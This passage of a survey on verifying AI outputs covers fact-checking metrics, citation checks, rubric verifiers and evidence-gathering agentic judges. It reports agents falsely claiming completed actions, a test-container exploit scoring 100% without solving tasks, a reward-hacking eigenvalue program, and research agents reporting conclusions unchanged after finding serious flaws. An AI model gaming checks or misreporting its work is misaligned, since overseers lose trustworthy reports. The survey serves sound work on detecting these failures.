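The choice of K strongly affects the scores. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with K = 64. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets K to the median number of claims in the answers under test. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that this makes the standard depend on the models it is supposed to measure. They argue that the right number depends on the question and how much detail the reader needs.

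### Omissions

Recall up to K counts true claims, whatever they are about. A report with 200 true sentences about the history of the diesel engine would have full recall at K = 200, and so would a report with 200 true sentences about electric buses that omits the new grid connection. Min and colleagues give a real example, a short biography of Mary I of England. It includes the facts that she was queen and that her father's annulment removed her from the line of succession, but leaves out how she returned to it. The biography has high precision despite this obvious gap.

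Even an accurate check cannot find facts missing from a report if it starts from the report's own sentences. Jafari and colleagues therefore start by retrieving other documents on the question and extracting facts from them. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. They keep the highest-rated facts and compute recall, the share of these facts that the answer covers, optionally weighting each fact by its rating. In a test on 200 varied prompts, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%.

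The model is old, and the low precision may partly reflect thin evidence, since most of the failed claims lacked support in the retrieved documents and relatively few contradicted them. The method could catch the missing grid connection if a retrieved document mentions it and the judge rates it highly, so it depends on the search and those ratings as well as on checking claims.

### Claims that lose their context

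Splitting a text can change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing method extracts the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million and puts the date and the exclusion in separate claims. A checker that finds a figure including the overseas departments may reject the shortened claim, although the original sentence was correct. Another method keeps the whole sentence as one claim, which scores zero even if only the year is wrong.

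*TriQua* keeps the main statement and attaches the date and the exclusion to it as separate qualifiers. The checker receives them together but marks each part separately, so a wrong year loses one of three points. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with the largest Qwen model tested, its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.082, compared with 0.085 for the method that splits everything and 0.090 for the one that keeps claims whole. The gain is small, and the method that splits everything sometimes ranked the biographies slightly better.

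Some sentences make no sense alone, such as "This would double the cost." The claim extractor in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) may produce no claim from such a sentence. This prevents a meaningless check but leaves the sentence unchecked. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several studies in which splitting did not consistently improve the verdicts. The effect of splitting varied with the length of the text and the strength of the verifier. A strong verifier may judge a short text just as well without splitting it.

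### Searching for evidence on each claim

Research reports are harder to check than biographies because no single source covers them. *DeepFact* (2026) tested methods that look up claims in search snippets, and the best was right on only 58.5% of claims from such reports, since the evidence was often spread across a document. A newer approach gives each claim to an agent that can search repeatedly and read what it finds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, proceed as follows:

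1. They divide the report into segments, which a model can process in parallel.
2. An agent extracts the statements in each segment that it can check, such as those with numbers, dates, places or names.
3. For each statement, the agent searches the web. It keeps the rest of the segment and the original request in view, which reduces the problem of lost context.
4. It labels the statement Right if the evidence supports it, Wrong if the evidence contradicts it, and Unknown if it can't find enough evidence.

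The score is the number of Right statements divided by the total number of statements. Wang and colleagues applied this method to 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial research systems, collected in the second half of 2025. Manus had the highest score, 82.3%, and Perplexity the lowest, 58.9%. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored between 76% and 77%, but DeepSeek made about 25 checkable statements per report and Gemini about 87. The score doesn't reflect this difference. It also treats Unknown statements the same as Wrong ones. Unknown statements were more common than Wrong ones in every system, and a claim about an obscure depot may be Unknown only because there is little about the depot online.

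Four experts labelled 80 statements to test the checking agent. The agent agreed with them 73% of the time, counting Wrong and Unknown as one category. An expert then re-examined 20 disagreements with the help of GPT-5.2 and sided with the agent in 70% of them. This suggests that the agent is right more than 73% of the time. But GPT-5.2 may have influenced the expert's judgment, and nobody re-examined the statements on which the agent and the first experts agreed, where both may have been wrong.

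### Why checking citations is not enough

Checking only the sources that the report cites takes less work than searching for other evidence, but it shows whether the sources support the report's sentences, not whether the sentences are true. Suppose the report gives the life of a bus battery as twelve years and cites a manufacturer's brochure with the same figure. The citation supports the sentence, but the sentence is false if cities that bought the bus had to replace the batteries after eight years. A true sentence can also cite an irrelevant page.

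*CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge to give two verdicts for each claim, one on the citation and one on the fact. The judge must base the citation verdict only on the source the report cites, without letting other sources make up for a bad citation. It may use all the available evidence for the verdict on the fact.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower check, testing whether a reference exists and whether its title, authors, venue and year are correct. This catches invented papers, but a real paper may still fail to support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real documents in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% did not support it. With a second judge model, the last figure was 10.6%.

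Uncited claims cause a further problem, because a citation check has no source to compare them with. *Nomad* (2026) gives every such claim a fixed score of 0.3 out of 1. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) checks each part of an answer only against the pages that the agent cites, and counts a part without citations as incorrect. Under either rule, a true uncited claim gets the same score as a false one. Skipping uncited claims would let a model protect a doubtful statement by leaving out its source. The presence of a citation is also weak evidence that a sentence is supported. In the Perplexity biographies from 2023, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

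### The arithmetic of many checks

Even an accurate checker makes many mistakes when it checks many claims. If each of the bus report's 200 independent claims has a 0.98 probability of being right, instead of 0.99, the chance of a report without any errors falls from 13% to about 2%, and the report has four wrong claims on average. The table gives the average results for a checker that reaches the correct verdict on 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones.

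| | Flagged as wrong | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 3.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| True claims | 9.8 | 186.2 | 196 |
| All claims | 13.6 | 186.4 | 200 |

The checker flags about 14 claims, of which about 4 are real errors. This is still useful, because a person now has to examine only 14 claims instead of 200. But a program that deleted every flagged claim would remove more true claims than false ones. For half the flags to be correct, the checker could wrongly flag only about 2% of true claims.

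A flag is more likely to be correct when errors are common. In the reports that Wang and colleagues checked, between 4% and 15% of statements were Wrong. If 10% of the 200 claims were wrong, the same checker would raise 28 flags, and 19 of them would mark real errors. As writing models improve, a growing share of flags will be false alarms unless the checkers improve too.

Real checkers can be much worse than 95%. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes systems that claimed to have found papers very close to a given research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and 3 of the 12 correct ones. This means 88% of their rejections were right, because most of the claims were wrong to begin with. A checker with the same error rates would flag about 52 claims in the bus report,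 and only about 3 of them would be real errors. Twelve correct claims are too few to measure a false-alarm rate precisely, but the example shows that how often a checker's flags are right depends heavily on how many of the claims are wrong.

The assumption that errors are independent also affects how they are distributed across reports. Suppose the 200 claims fall into 20 groups of ten, and every claim in a group rests on the same figure, so all ten are right or wrong together. If each figure has a 0.98 probability of being right, a report still has four wrong claims on average. But the chance that it has none is now 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and any report with errors has at least ten. Some errors do seem to spread this way. Min and colleagues found more errors in the later parts of biographies, and suggest that earlier mistakes are one cause.

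The checker's mistakes can cluster as well. If they were independent, a checker that is right 95% of the time would almost never pass every claim in a group of ten wrong ones. But if it misreads the document the claims rest on, it may pass all ten, and a reader will see ten confirmations of the same error.

For the same reason, repeating a check may help less than it would if the two checks' mistakes were unrelated. In that case, rechecking the 13.6 flagged claims would leave about 4.1 flags, 3.6 of them real, but the same model with the same sources is likely to repeat many of its mistakes.

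### Splitting an agent's task into criteria

Small checks can also help trace an error back through an agent's run. Liu, Li and Tan used two judges and an arbiter to link wrong answers to the rounds of web browsing where related content appeared. Reviewers confirmed 311 of 317 links. A link shows where to look in the run record, but it doesn't identify the step where the agent first went wrong.

When the agent's job is to act rather than to write, developers split the task into requirements. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues released in April 2026, works in this way. It judges agents that use websites, from their actions, their final answers and screenshots. For the Lisbon booking, it would work roughly as follows:

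1. A model writes a rubric from the request alone, before it sees the run. The criteria might be to find the existing reservation, to find the same type of room on 14 March for at most €40 extra, and to make the change.
2. A model rates each screenshot for its relevance to each criterion.
3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots, and a model extracts the evidence from them.
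4. A model scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's actions and words alone and once with the screenshots. A difference between the scores may reveal that the agent claimed something the screen never showed.
5. A separate pass looks for side effects that the rubric could not anticipate, such as an unrequested breakfast.
6. A final check gives the outcome score, separately from the process score that comes from the rubric.

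The Universal Verifier chooses screenshots separately for each criterion because the record of a run can be long. Two older verifiers handle this differently. WebVoyager puts all the screenshots into one prompt, up to a limit, and WebJudge selects those most relevant to the task as a whole. Both can miss a detail that was visible for only one step. In one run, the Universal Verifier caught an agent reporting that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, when the summary the agent had opened gave 2.8%. Checking each criterion this way takes many model calls. One typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria required 65.

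The rubric can introduce errors. Rosset and colleagues found that models writing rubrics often add criteria that the user never asked for. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed under that rubric, but scored 5 out of 6 and passed when the rubric covered only the request. They now instruct the model to include only what the task requires, and informally estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the verifier's total improvement.

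They also separate writing the rubric from scoring, because when a single prompt did both, the model wrote criteria that suited what the agent had done. However, a model that knows nothing about an application may write criteria that refer to files or buttons that don't exist. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the verifier inspect the application or the recording before it writes the rubric. To limit the risk of tailored criteria, it requires every mandatory criterion to follow from the user's instruction, and the verifier may use what it learns from the inspection only to interpret the criteria and find evidence. On a set of recorded runs with human labels, this verifier was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best of three other judges. On the hardest runs, the figures were 70.4% and 65.7%. The paper doesn't compare this verifier with the Universal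 Verifier, so its results don't show whether it is better to write the rubric before or after the inspection.

Dependent criteria, which penalise one early error repeatedly, need a different fix. One task asked for the net worth of the member with the longest surname across two boy bands. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly reported Timberlake's net worth. The Universal Verifier judges each step by whether it was reasonable given what the agent had found so far, so the agent loses points only for choosing the wrong person, though the task still counts as a failure in the outcome score.

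*VeriCUA* declares success only if a run meets every mandatory criterion. If there are five criteria, and each check is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a run that meets all five will pass only 77% of the time. A run that fails one criterion will pass about 4% of the time. Requiring every check to succeed therefore keeps out most failures but also rejects many good runs.

### Agreement with people

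Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of agent runs that people had labelled for both process and outcome. Microsoft's own experts labelled 140 of the runs. The company Browserbase managed the labelling of another 106, with at least two annotators per run.

The table shows agreement on outcomes. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that the verifier accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejected.

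| Verifier and model | Microsoft set: κ | False positives | False negatives | Browserbase set: κ | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
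| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

With their original models, WebVoyager accepted at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%, while the Universal Verifier accepted 1% to 8%. Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to the Universal Verifier's design, because giving the older verifiers GPT-5.2 improved their overall agreement only modestly, and lowered WebJudge's on one set.

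The false-positive rates are weaker evidence for this conclusion. On the Microsoft set, switching to the newer model alone cut WebVoyager's rate from 45% to 10%. But WebVoyager then rejected 44% of successful runs, while the Universal Verifier rejected 32% and accepted fewer failures. So the design helps, even if much of the fall in false positives came from the model.

The agreement figures warrant caution for two reasons. The developers used the Microsoft set while designing the verifier, so the results on it may be too favorable. On the Browserbase set, annotators had already seen the verifier's verdict and reasoning when they gave the labels used in the table. Before they saw these, their agreement with the verifier was only κ = 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. Two people judging independently agreed with each other at κ = 0.57. The claim that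 the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore holds only for the labels given after annotators saw its output.

Of the 34 outcome verdicts that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure. The verifier may have shown them failures they had missed, and one annotator admitted to sometimes filling gaps with "likely true" background knowledge. Some annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation, and the study can't separate the two effects.

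The choice of verifier can change a published result considerably. WebVoyager's own verifier counted 90.6% of GPT-5's runs on the benchmark as successful, while the Universal Verifier counted 71.0%. The true rate may lie between them, since the first tends to accept failures and the second tends to reject successes. A verifier that rejects a third of good runs can still be useful for selecting training examples, where accepting a failure usually does more harm than discarding a success, but it is less suitable for measuring how often an agent succeeds.

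### An agent as the designer of the verifier

The Universal Verifier consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and one expert refined it over 32 experiments in three weeks. Rosset and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could do the expert's work. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the code and the general design principles, but blanked out all the prompts. The agent had to raise κ on the Microsoft set without raising the false-positive rate, and the setup automatically reversed any change that broke this rule. A second agent checked the prompts for memorised test examples.

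The agent completed its experiments in about a day. Its verifier levelled off at a κ of about 0.55, while the expert's reached about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is about 80% of 0.7. They found that the agent made cautious changes, adjusting thresholds and rewording rules to address individual failures. The expert noticed that the verifier was failing many runs over trivial matters and concluded that it should separate minor faults from critical ones. General insights like this produced the largest improvements.

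In a second experiment, the agent started from the expert's best version and improved on it. Its most useful change was to show the rubric score to the model that judges the outcome. If a run had earned at least 95% of the points, that model had to identify a specific critical problem before it could mark the run as a failure. However, κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 when the same prompts were run several times, because the model writes a somewhat different rubric each time. The test set had only 140 runs, so some of the agent's improvement over the expert may have been luck.

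## The view that the verifier must obtain evidence from outside the record

A rubric for the Lisbon booking can include a criterion for the new date. But if the hotel accepted the request and then dropped it, a verifier that sees only the run record can't detect this, even with smaller questions or better training.

The cost of the missing fact can be calculated. Suppose many runs end with identical records, and the hotel really makes the change in a fraction p of them. On average, the share that a judge gets right from the record alone is at most

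max(p, 1 − p).

If p is 0.9, the best policy is to pass every run, which is right 90% of the time and catches none of the failures. Longer reasoning can't improve on this, but one query to the hotel's database would settle each case. If p is 0.999, the query may not be worth making. The argument's strength therefore depends on how often the record lacks the deciding fact.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that in one clinical benchmark, a tool reports a change to the health records that it never makes, and the grading program accepts the report as evidence. Of the benchmark's 300 cases, 150 require an action, and the grader doesn't check the records for the change in any of them, so an agent can get credit for a change that never happened.

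### Letting a model check with tools

Researchers were letting models look up evidence about their own answers before agents became common. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, used this loop for factual questions:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It writes a search query to test the answer, and a program returns up to 400 characters from the top web page. The model may search several times.
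3. It writes a critique based on the results.
4. It corrects the answer and starts again, for at most three rounds.

On three sets of questions, the loop raised ChatGPT's average F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by 7.7 points. When the model supplied the evidence from memory instead of searching, the gain was 2.3 points. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it.

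Tools made less difference in mathematics, where the model wrote short programs and was given the results of running them. On GSM8K, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with those results and to 77.0% without them. On another set of problems, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell with or without the results.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no convincing case in which prompting a model to criticise its own answers had improved them on general tasks. Many apparent successes depended on unrealistic help. Some studies used the correct answers to decide when the model should try again, which hid the cases where it would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. Others used a poor prompt for the first attempt and a good one for the correction.

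Self-correction worked when the model had reliable external feedback, for example from running code. It also worked after training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples, and on tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check one name at a time.

Kamoi and colleagues also call it unfair to give a tool only to the correction stage when the first attempt could have used it. This objection applies to the factual questions in *CRITIC*, but Gou and colleagues also tested ReAct, which searches while it answers. ChatGPT averaged 61.6 with ReAct and 69.8 with the correction loop, so access to search doesn't explain the whole gain.

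Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty for models was finding errors, since they could usually fix an answer once they had reliable feedback. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 800 runs in which agents carried out research projects and could execute code. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. A judge model assigned these labels, and the researchers have less confidence in labels about an agent's reasoning than in those based on files. Still, the result suggests that finding an error is often not enough, and something outside the agent may have to block the report until the agent deals with the flaw.

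Verifiers can also obtain more evidence than before. The search tool in *CRITIC* returned a few lines of a web page, while a current verifier can open an agent's entire workspace and run the programs in it.

### Programs that inspect the final state

Many benchmarks get outside evidence from an ordinary program that inspects the final state. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes such programs for 127 tasks that agents carry out through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside systems. Each task starts from a prepared state, such as a folder of files or a filled database. After the agent finishes, a script checks the resulting state, and the system restores the starting state for the next run.

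In one task, the agent has to collect contact details from a folder of files, write them to a table and answer questions in a separate file. Claude Sonnet 4 did this correctly and passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also created the required files, but their contents were wrong, so the script failed the run. A check that the files existed would have passed both runs. In a database task, the script failed a run because the tables the agent had to set up were missing required rows and indexes.

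Such scripts catch failures in runs that seem to end normally. For every model in the paper's breakdown of failures, more than half were of this kind, with no crash, malformed tool call or other explicit sign of trouble. The models date from 2025 and their scores are out of date, but a closing message is least likely to reveal this kind of failure.

The scripts take a long time to write. They average 210 lines, and each task took an expert three to five hours even with help from AI agents, or roughly 400 to 600 hours for the whole set. The experts also altered the final state by hand to confirm that each script accepted correct results and rejected wrong ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this process is hard to scale. It also restricts the choice of tasks, because their instructions for designing tasks rule out open-ended outcomes, so the benchmark could not include the bus report.

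Even careful checking scripts miss errors. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about having models write checking programs, but it also audited the official checkers for several benchmarks by running deliberately faulty results through them, such as a correct solution with one step removed. The table covers tasks on which the audit could run.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed defect | Kind of defect |
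|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 57 | Accepts a near-miss, or can't distinguish a correct run from doing nothing by comparing databases |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 | Accepts a wrong result or rejects a correct one |
| DeepSWE (software) | 106 | 36 | Gives full marks to a solution with one block of changes removed |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 | Accepts a faulty output |
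| TB-Science | 39 | 3 | Accepts a faulty output |

On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the official program rejected an agent that did nothing, but it caught only about half of the near-misses. On another 24, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, for example when an airline agent has to refuse a request. Comparing databases can't distinguish a proper refusal from doing nothing, and 23 of these tasks had no other scored check.

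In Agents' Last Exam, one grading program compared five totals from a set of processed transactions but didn't check which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". The program inspected the final state, but its author had chosen too few facts to compare.

Scripts also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task, and in another seven the environment had broken or the task was impossible, such as showing the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

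Dong and colleagues found different rates of wrong verdicts on different benchmarks. On OSWorld, where scripts inspect the final state of a desktop computer, eight of 57 failures were valid solutions that the script didn't recognise. On WorkArena, which checks the fields of business records, they found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures. They sampled only failures, so their figures don't show how often the benchmarks accept bad work.

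Developers may not notice such errors, because a failure caused by the verifier looks like one caused by a weak agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the verifiers for one benchmark, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases. Some tasks set an accuracy threshold that the prescribed method could not meet. The researchers found these thresholds by solving every case with that method and measuring the remaining error.

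An agent may also tamper with the place where the evidence is collected. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three software benchmarks without solving a single task. The official verifiers ran their tests inside a container (an isolated computing environment) that the agent could modify, and they relied on whatever the tests printed.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the final state should overrule the record when both bear on a requirement. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, and the database shows whether it did. In one banking task, they took a successful run and removed only the call that logged the customer's identity check. The conversation still showed the customer giving a date of birth and address. The altered run passed a checking program that accepted the conversation as proof, but failed one that required the database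 entry. The official verdict was also a fail. Under their rule, the record is still needed where it is the only evidence that a requirement was met, such as asking for confirmation before acting.

### A judge that decides what to look at

A script makes the same checks on every run. An agentic judge can choose its checks according to what it finds. You and colleagues define the process with four formulas:

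a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

o_t = Ω(a_t)

s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

verdict = g(s_T)

The state s_t contains all the information the judge has at step t. At the start, this is the output and the context supplied with it. The policy π selects an action a_t, such as opening a file or querying a database. Ω carries out the action and returns an observation o_t, which the update u adds to the state. After the last step, T, the function g turns the final state into a verdict.

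For the Lisbon booking, s₀ holds the user's request and the run record. The judge looks up reservation LX482 and finds that it still starts on 12 March. With this result in its state, the judge searches for another reservation in the guest's name on 14 March, in case the agent cancelled the first one and made a new booking. It finds none and fails the run.

The definition of agentic judging covers both fixed and adaptive sequences of checks. It excludes judges that only repeat an overall score and take a vote, but includes groups of judges that criticise each other's reasons, even if none of them obtains a new fact. The argument about missing evidence supports only judges that obtain that evidence. In the survey's own comparison on preference benchmarks, the gains from agentic judging were uneven.

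### How Agent-as-a-Verifier builds a verdict

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, turn this loop into a strict procedure. Language models fill six separate roles, and an ordinary program coordinates them:

1. The program collects the task, the run record, the agent's final answer and the workspace it left behind, with a snapshot from before the run if one exists.
2. An extractor lists the claims behind the agent's result and notes which claims depend on others. It finishes before any check begins, so the findings can't influence what the system examines.
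3. A compiler writes the conditions for accepting the final result. It sees the task and information about the starting state, but not the record, the answer or the finished workspace. This prevents the agent from substituting an easier goal, such as passing the tests supplied with the task.
4. A critic looks for situations in which every condition holds but the task isn't done, or the task is done but a condition fails. The system revises the conditions in response. If an objection still stands after four rounds, the result stays unverified.
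5. For each condition, one model proposes a way to check it, another runs the check, and a third reviews whether the check was suitable and ran properly. The reviewer can order it to run again.
6. The coordinating program combines the reviewed evidence into a verdict. No model can award a pass by itself.

Each condition also specifies the minimum evidence needed to settle it. For the booking, the compiler might require that the hotel's database contain a reservation for 14 March. The reply "request accepted" comes from the run record, so it could neither satisfy nor refute this condition. The five possible verdicts are listed below from best to worst.

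| Verdict | Evidence on the final result |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds, all the evidence is conclusive, and some of it comes from the delivered state |
| Supported | Every condition holds and some evidence comes from the delivered state, but some evidence is limited |
| Partial | No check failed, but at least one necessary check was impossible |
| Unverified | A check didn't complete properly, or all the evidence comes from the record |
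| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory condition fails |

A missing check therefore never counts as a pass. If the verifier can't reach the hotel's database, the best verdict it can give is Partial. Crashes, timeouts and unreadable outputs also don't count in the agent's favour. A faulty step in the agent's reasoning doesn't automatically refute its final result, since the result may still meet every condition.

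Sun and colleagues separated the roles less strictly in their experiments than in their design. They told each model in its prompt which tools it could use, but the software they used didn't fully enforce those limits. Models also write the conditions and review the evidence, so the verdict can still be wrong if they overlook a requirement.

### Results against a judge that reads the record

Sun and colleagues compared their verifier with *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, which ranks runs by reading their records. They used five recorded runs of each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. All five runs had passed in 50 tasks and failed in three, so the choice of run mattered only in the other 36. They replayed each run's commands in the task's official environment to recover its final state.

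| Method | Verifying model | Successes in 36 mixed pools | Successes in all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written scores | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, token probabilities | DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 28 | about 78 |

When both methods used GPT-5.6 Luna, gathering evidence won six more tasks than reading the record. But the record-reading method was designed to use token probabilities, which aren't available for that model, so it used written scores instead. Of the 180 scores it gave to runs in the mixed pools, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and small differences often decided which run was chosen. The published result for record reading with token probabilities is only about two tasks behind evidence gathering, although it comes from a different model.

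The scoring also gives Agent-as-a-Verifier credit for a tie at the top if any of the tied runs passed the benchmark, even though a user who has to pick one of them might pick a failure. The comparison favours gathering evidence, but 36 tasks from one benchmark are too few to show how large the advantage is.

The verifier can also work alongside an agent, which submits claims as it goes. If the verifier refutes a claim, it returns the refutation with a counterexample. On two of the three benchmarks below, if the agent tried to stop without a completed verdict, the system sent it back to work, up to three times for each final claim.

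| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier | Solved only alone | Solved only with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 6 | 16 |
| CyberGym, selected tasks | 50 | 37 | 45 | 3 | 11 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct value by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The verifier used algebra to show that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it. The verifier did this without using any hidden state, so better judgment contributes to the system's results as well as better evidence.

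The main drawback is that working with the verifier took roughly ten times as long. Checking one finished run took tens of minutes, while the record-reading method needed about five comparisons per task at a few seconds each. Some of the improvement on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench may come from the extra time and attempts, because the agent working alone didn't get an equal amount of computation. On CyberGym both versions had the same two-hour limit per task, which makes that gain harder to explain by time alone. Each version attempted each task only once.

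### Where the verifier still went wrong

The six misses among the 36 mixed pools fall into three pairs. In two pools, the verifier accepted a failed run because it judged the run against the agent's own finished work. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database. The verifier checked the recovered contents against the database that the agent had repaired, so its evidence was circular even though it came from the final state.

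In two other pools, the verifier rejected the only successful run because it read an instruction too literally. In a video-processing task, for example, it rejected the program for importing Python's standard "sys" module because the task had named three other modules. In the last two pools, the verifier couldn't run the decisive checks. One check needed an image-segmentation model that couldn't run in the verifier's restricted environment, so no run was rated above Unverified and the ranking had little evidence to use.

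Sun and colleagues repeated some of the faulty checks with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in every role. On a task that asked for the fifth most similar document to a query, Luna had treated the agent's own incorrect ranking as proof that the answer was correct. Terra confirmed only what the record and the file contained, and gave a verdict of Partial. In another run of the task, Luna rejected a correct result because no tool output showed a software package's version number, while Terra found other evidence of the version and accepted the result. But Terra made the same mistakes as Luna on the recovered database and the "sys" module. Using a better model helped more with finding and interpreting evidence than with deciding what the task required.

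### The eigenvalue task

One run in this collection passed the benchmark although its program broke the rule printed in the task. The agent had to write a fast program that takes a matrix A, a square table of up to ten rows, and finds its dominant eigenvalue λ and a matching eigenvector v. These satisfy

A v = λ v,

so multiplying v by the matrix has the same effect as multiplying it by the single number λ. The dominant eigenvalue is the one with the largest magnitude. The task required the two sides to agree within the tolerance of NumPy, a standard numerical library for Python.

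For matrices with two rows, (a, b) and (c, d), the agent's program used a shortcut. The first row of the equation says that a v₁ + b v₂ = λ v₁, and one solution is

v = (b, λ − a).

The program used this formula whenever b wasn't zero. The algebra is correct, but computers store numbers with limited precision. After testing 4,083 arrays, the verifier found a matrix for which the program failed, with these approximate entries:

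a = −5.4 × 10²³, b = −5.4 × 10²³

c = −0.53, d = 0.93

Here the exact value of λ − a is about −0.5. Near 5.4 × 10²³, however, neighbouring numbers in the computer's format are about 67 million apart. The program therefore stored λ as exactly the same number as a, and λ − a became 0. After scaling, the eigenvector was (−1, 0), which gives

A v = (5.4 × 10²³, 0.53)

λ v = (5.4 × 10²³, 0)

The second entries differ by 0.53, far more than the tolerance allows when one of them is zero. The equivalent formula v = (λ − d, c) avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers and passes the same test, as does NumPy's routine. The matrix therefore had an acceptable answer, and the failure came from the program.

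The benchmark missed this because its two correctness tests both reset the random number generator to the same starting point, so both tested the same ordinary matrix of each size. The speed test generated another 100 matrices of each size but never checked the answers. The verifier returned a verdict of Refuted and saved the matrix and both sides of the equation so that anyone could repeat the calculation.

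Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking, meaning that it gained the reward without meeting the task's requirement. The evidence also fits an ordinary numerical bug that weak tests failed to catch. Entries this far apart in size are unusual, though the task set no limit on them. The agent's record also contained a clue: one of its later stress tests had reported a failure on a two-row matrix, and the agent kept the formula anyway. The record could have made a careful judge suspicious, but running the program produced a specific input on which it fails. The selection experiment treats the benchmark's verdict as the truth, so the verifier gets no credit for a correct refutation like this one.

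### Judging a research project from its files

Checking the work of research agents involves both hidden evidence and very long records. Each run that Fei and colleagues examined goes from a research question through reading, experiments and analysis to a written report, and some records exceed four million characters. The agents also leave behind code, data and earlier drafts. The report may describe an experiment that the code never performed.

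Their judge, Claude Opus 5 running as an agent, starts a new session for each run so that it can't carry over conclusions from other runs. It has the task, the full record, the final files and, where they exist, the reference results. A small program gives it a timeline and a history of each file, and it then searches the record for the passages it needs instead of reading from beginning to end. It must judge the final version of the work, because agents often abandon earlier ones.

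The judge also repeats some calculations. It first checks whether the size and units of a result are plausible. One agent reported a contact area between a protein and DNA of 47 square ångströms, where the expected value was above 1,000, which pointed to a mistake in units. The judge runs code again only if a number looks suspicious, it can't resolve the question by reading, and the calculation takes little compute. Repeating whole projects would take too long, since each judgment has a nominal limit of 90 minutes.

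Several cases show why the report alone is insufficient:

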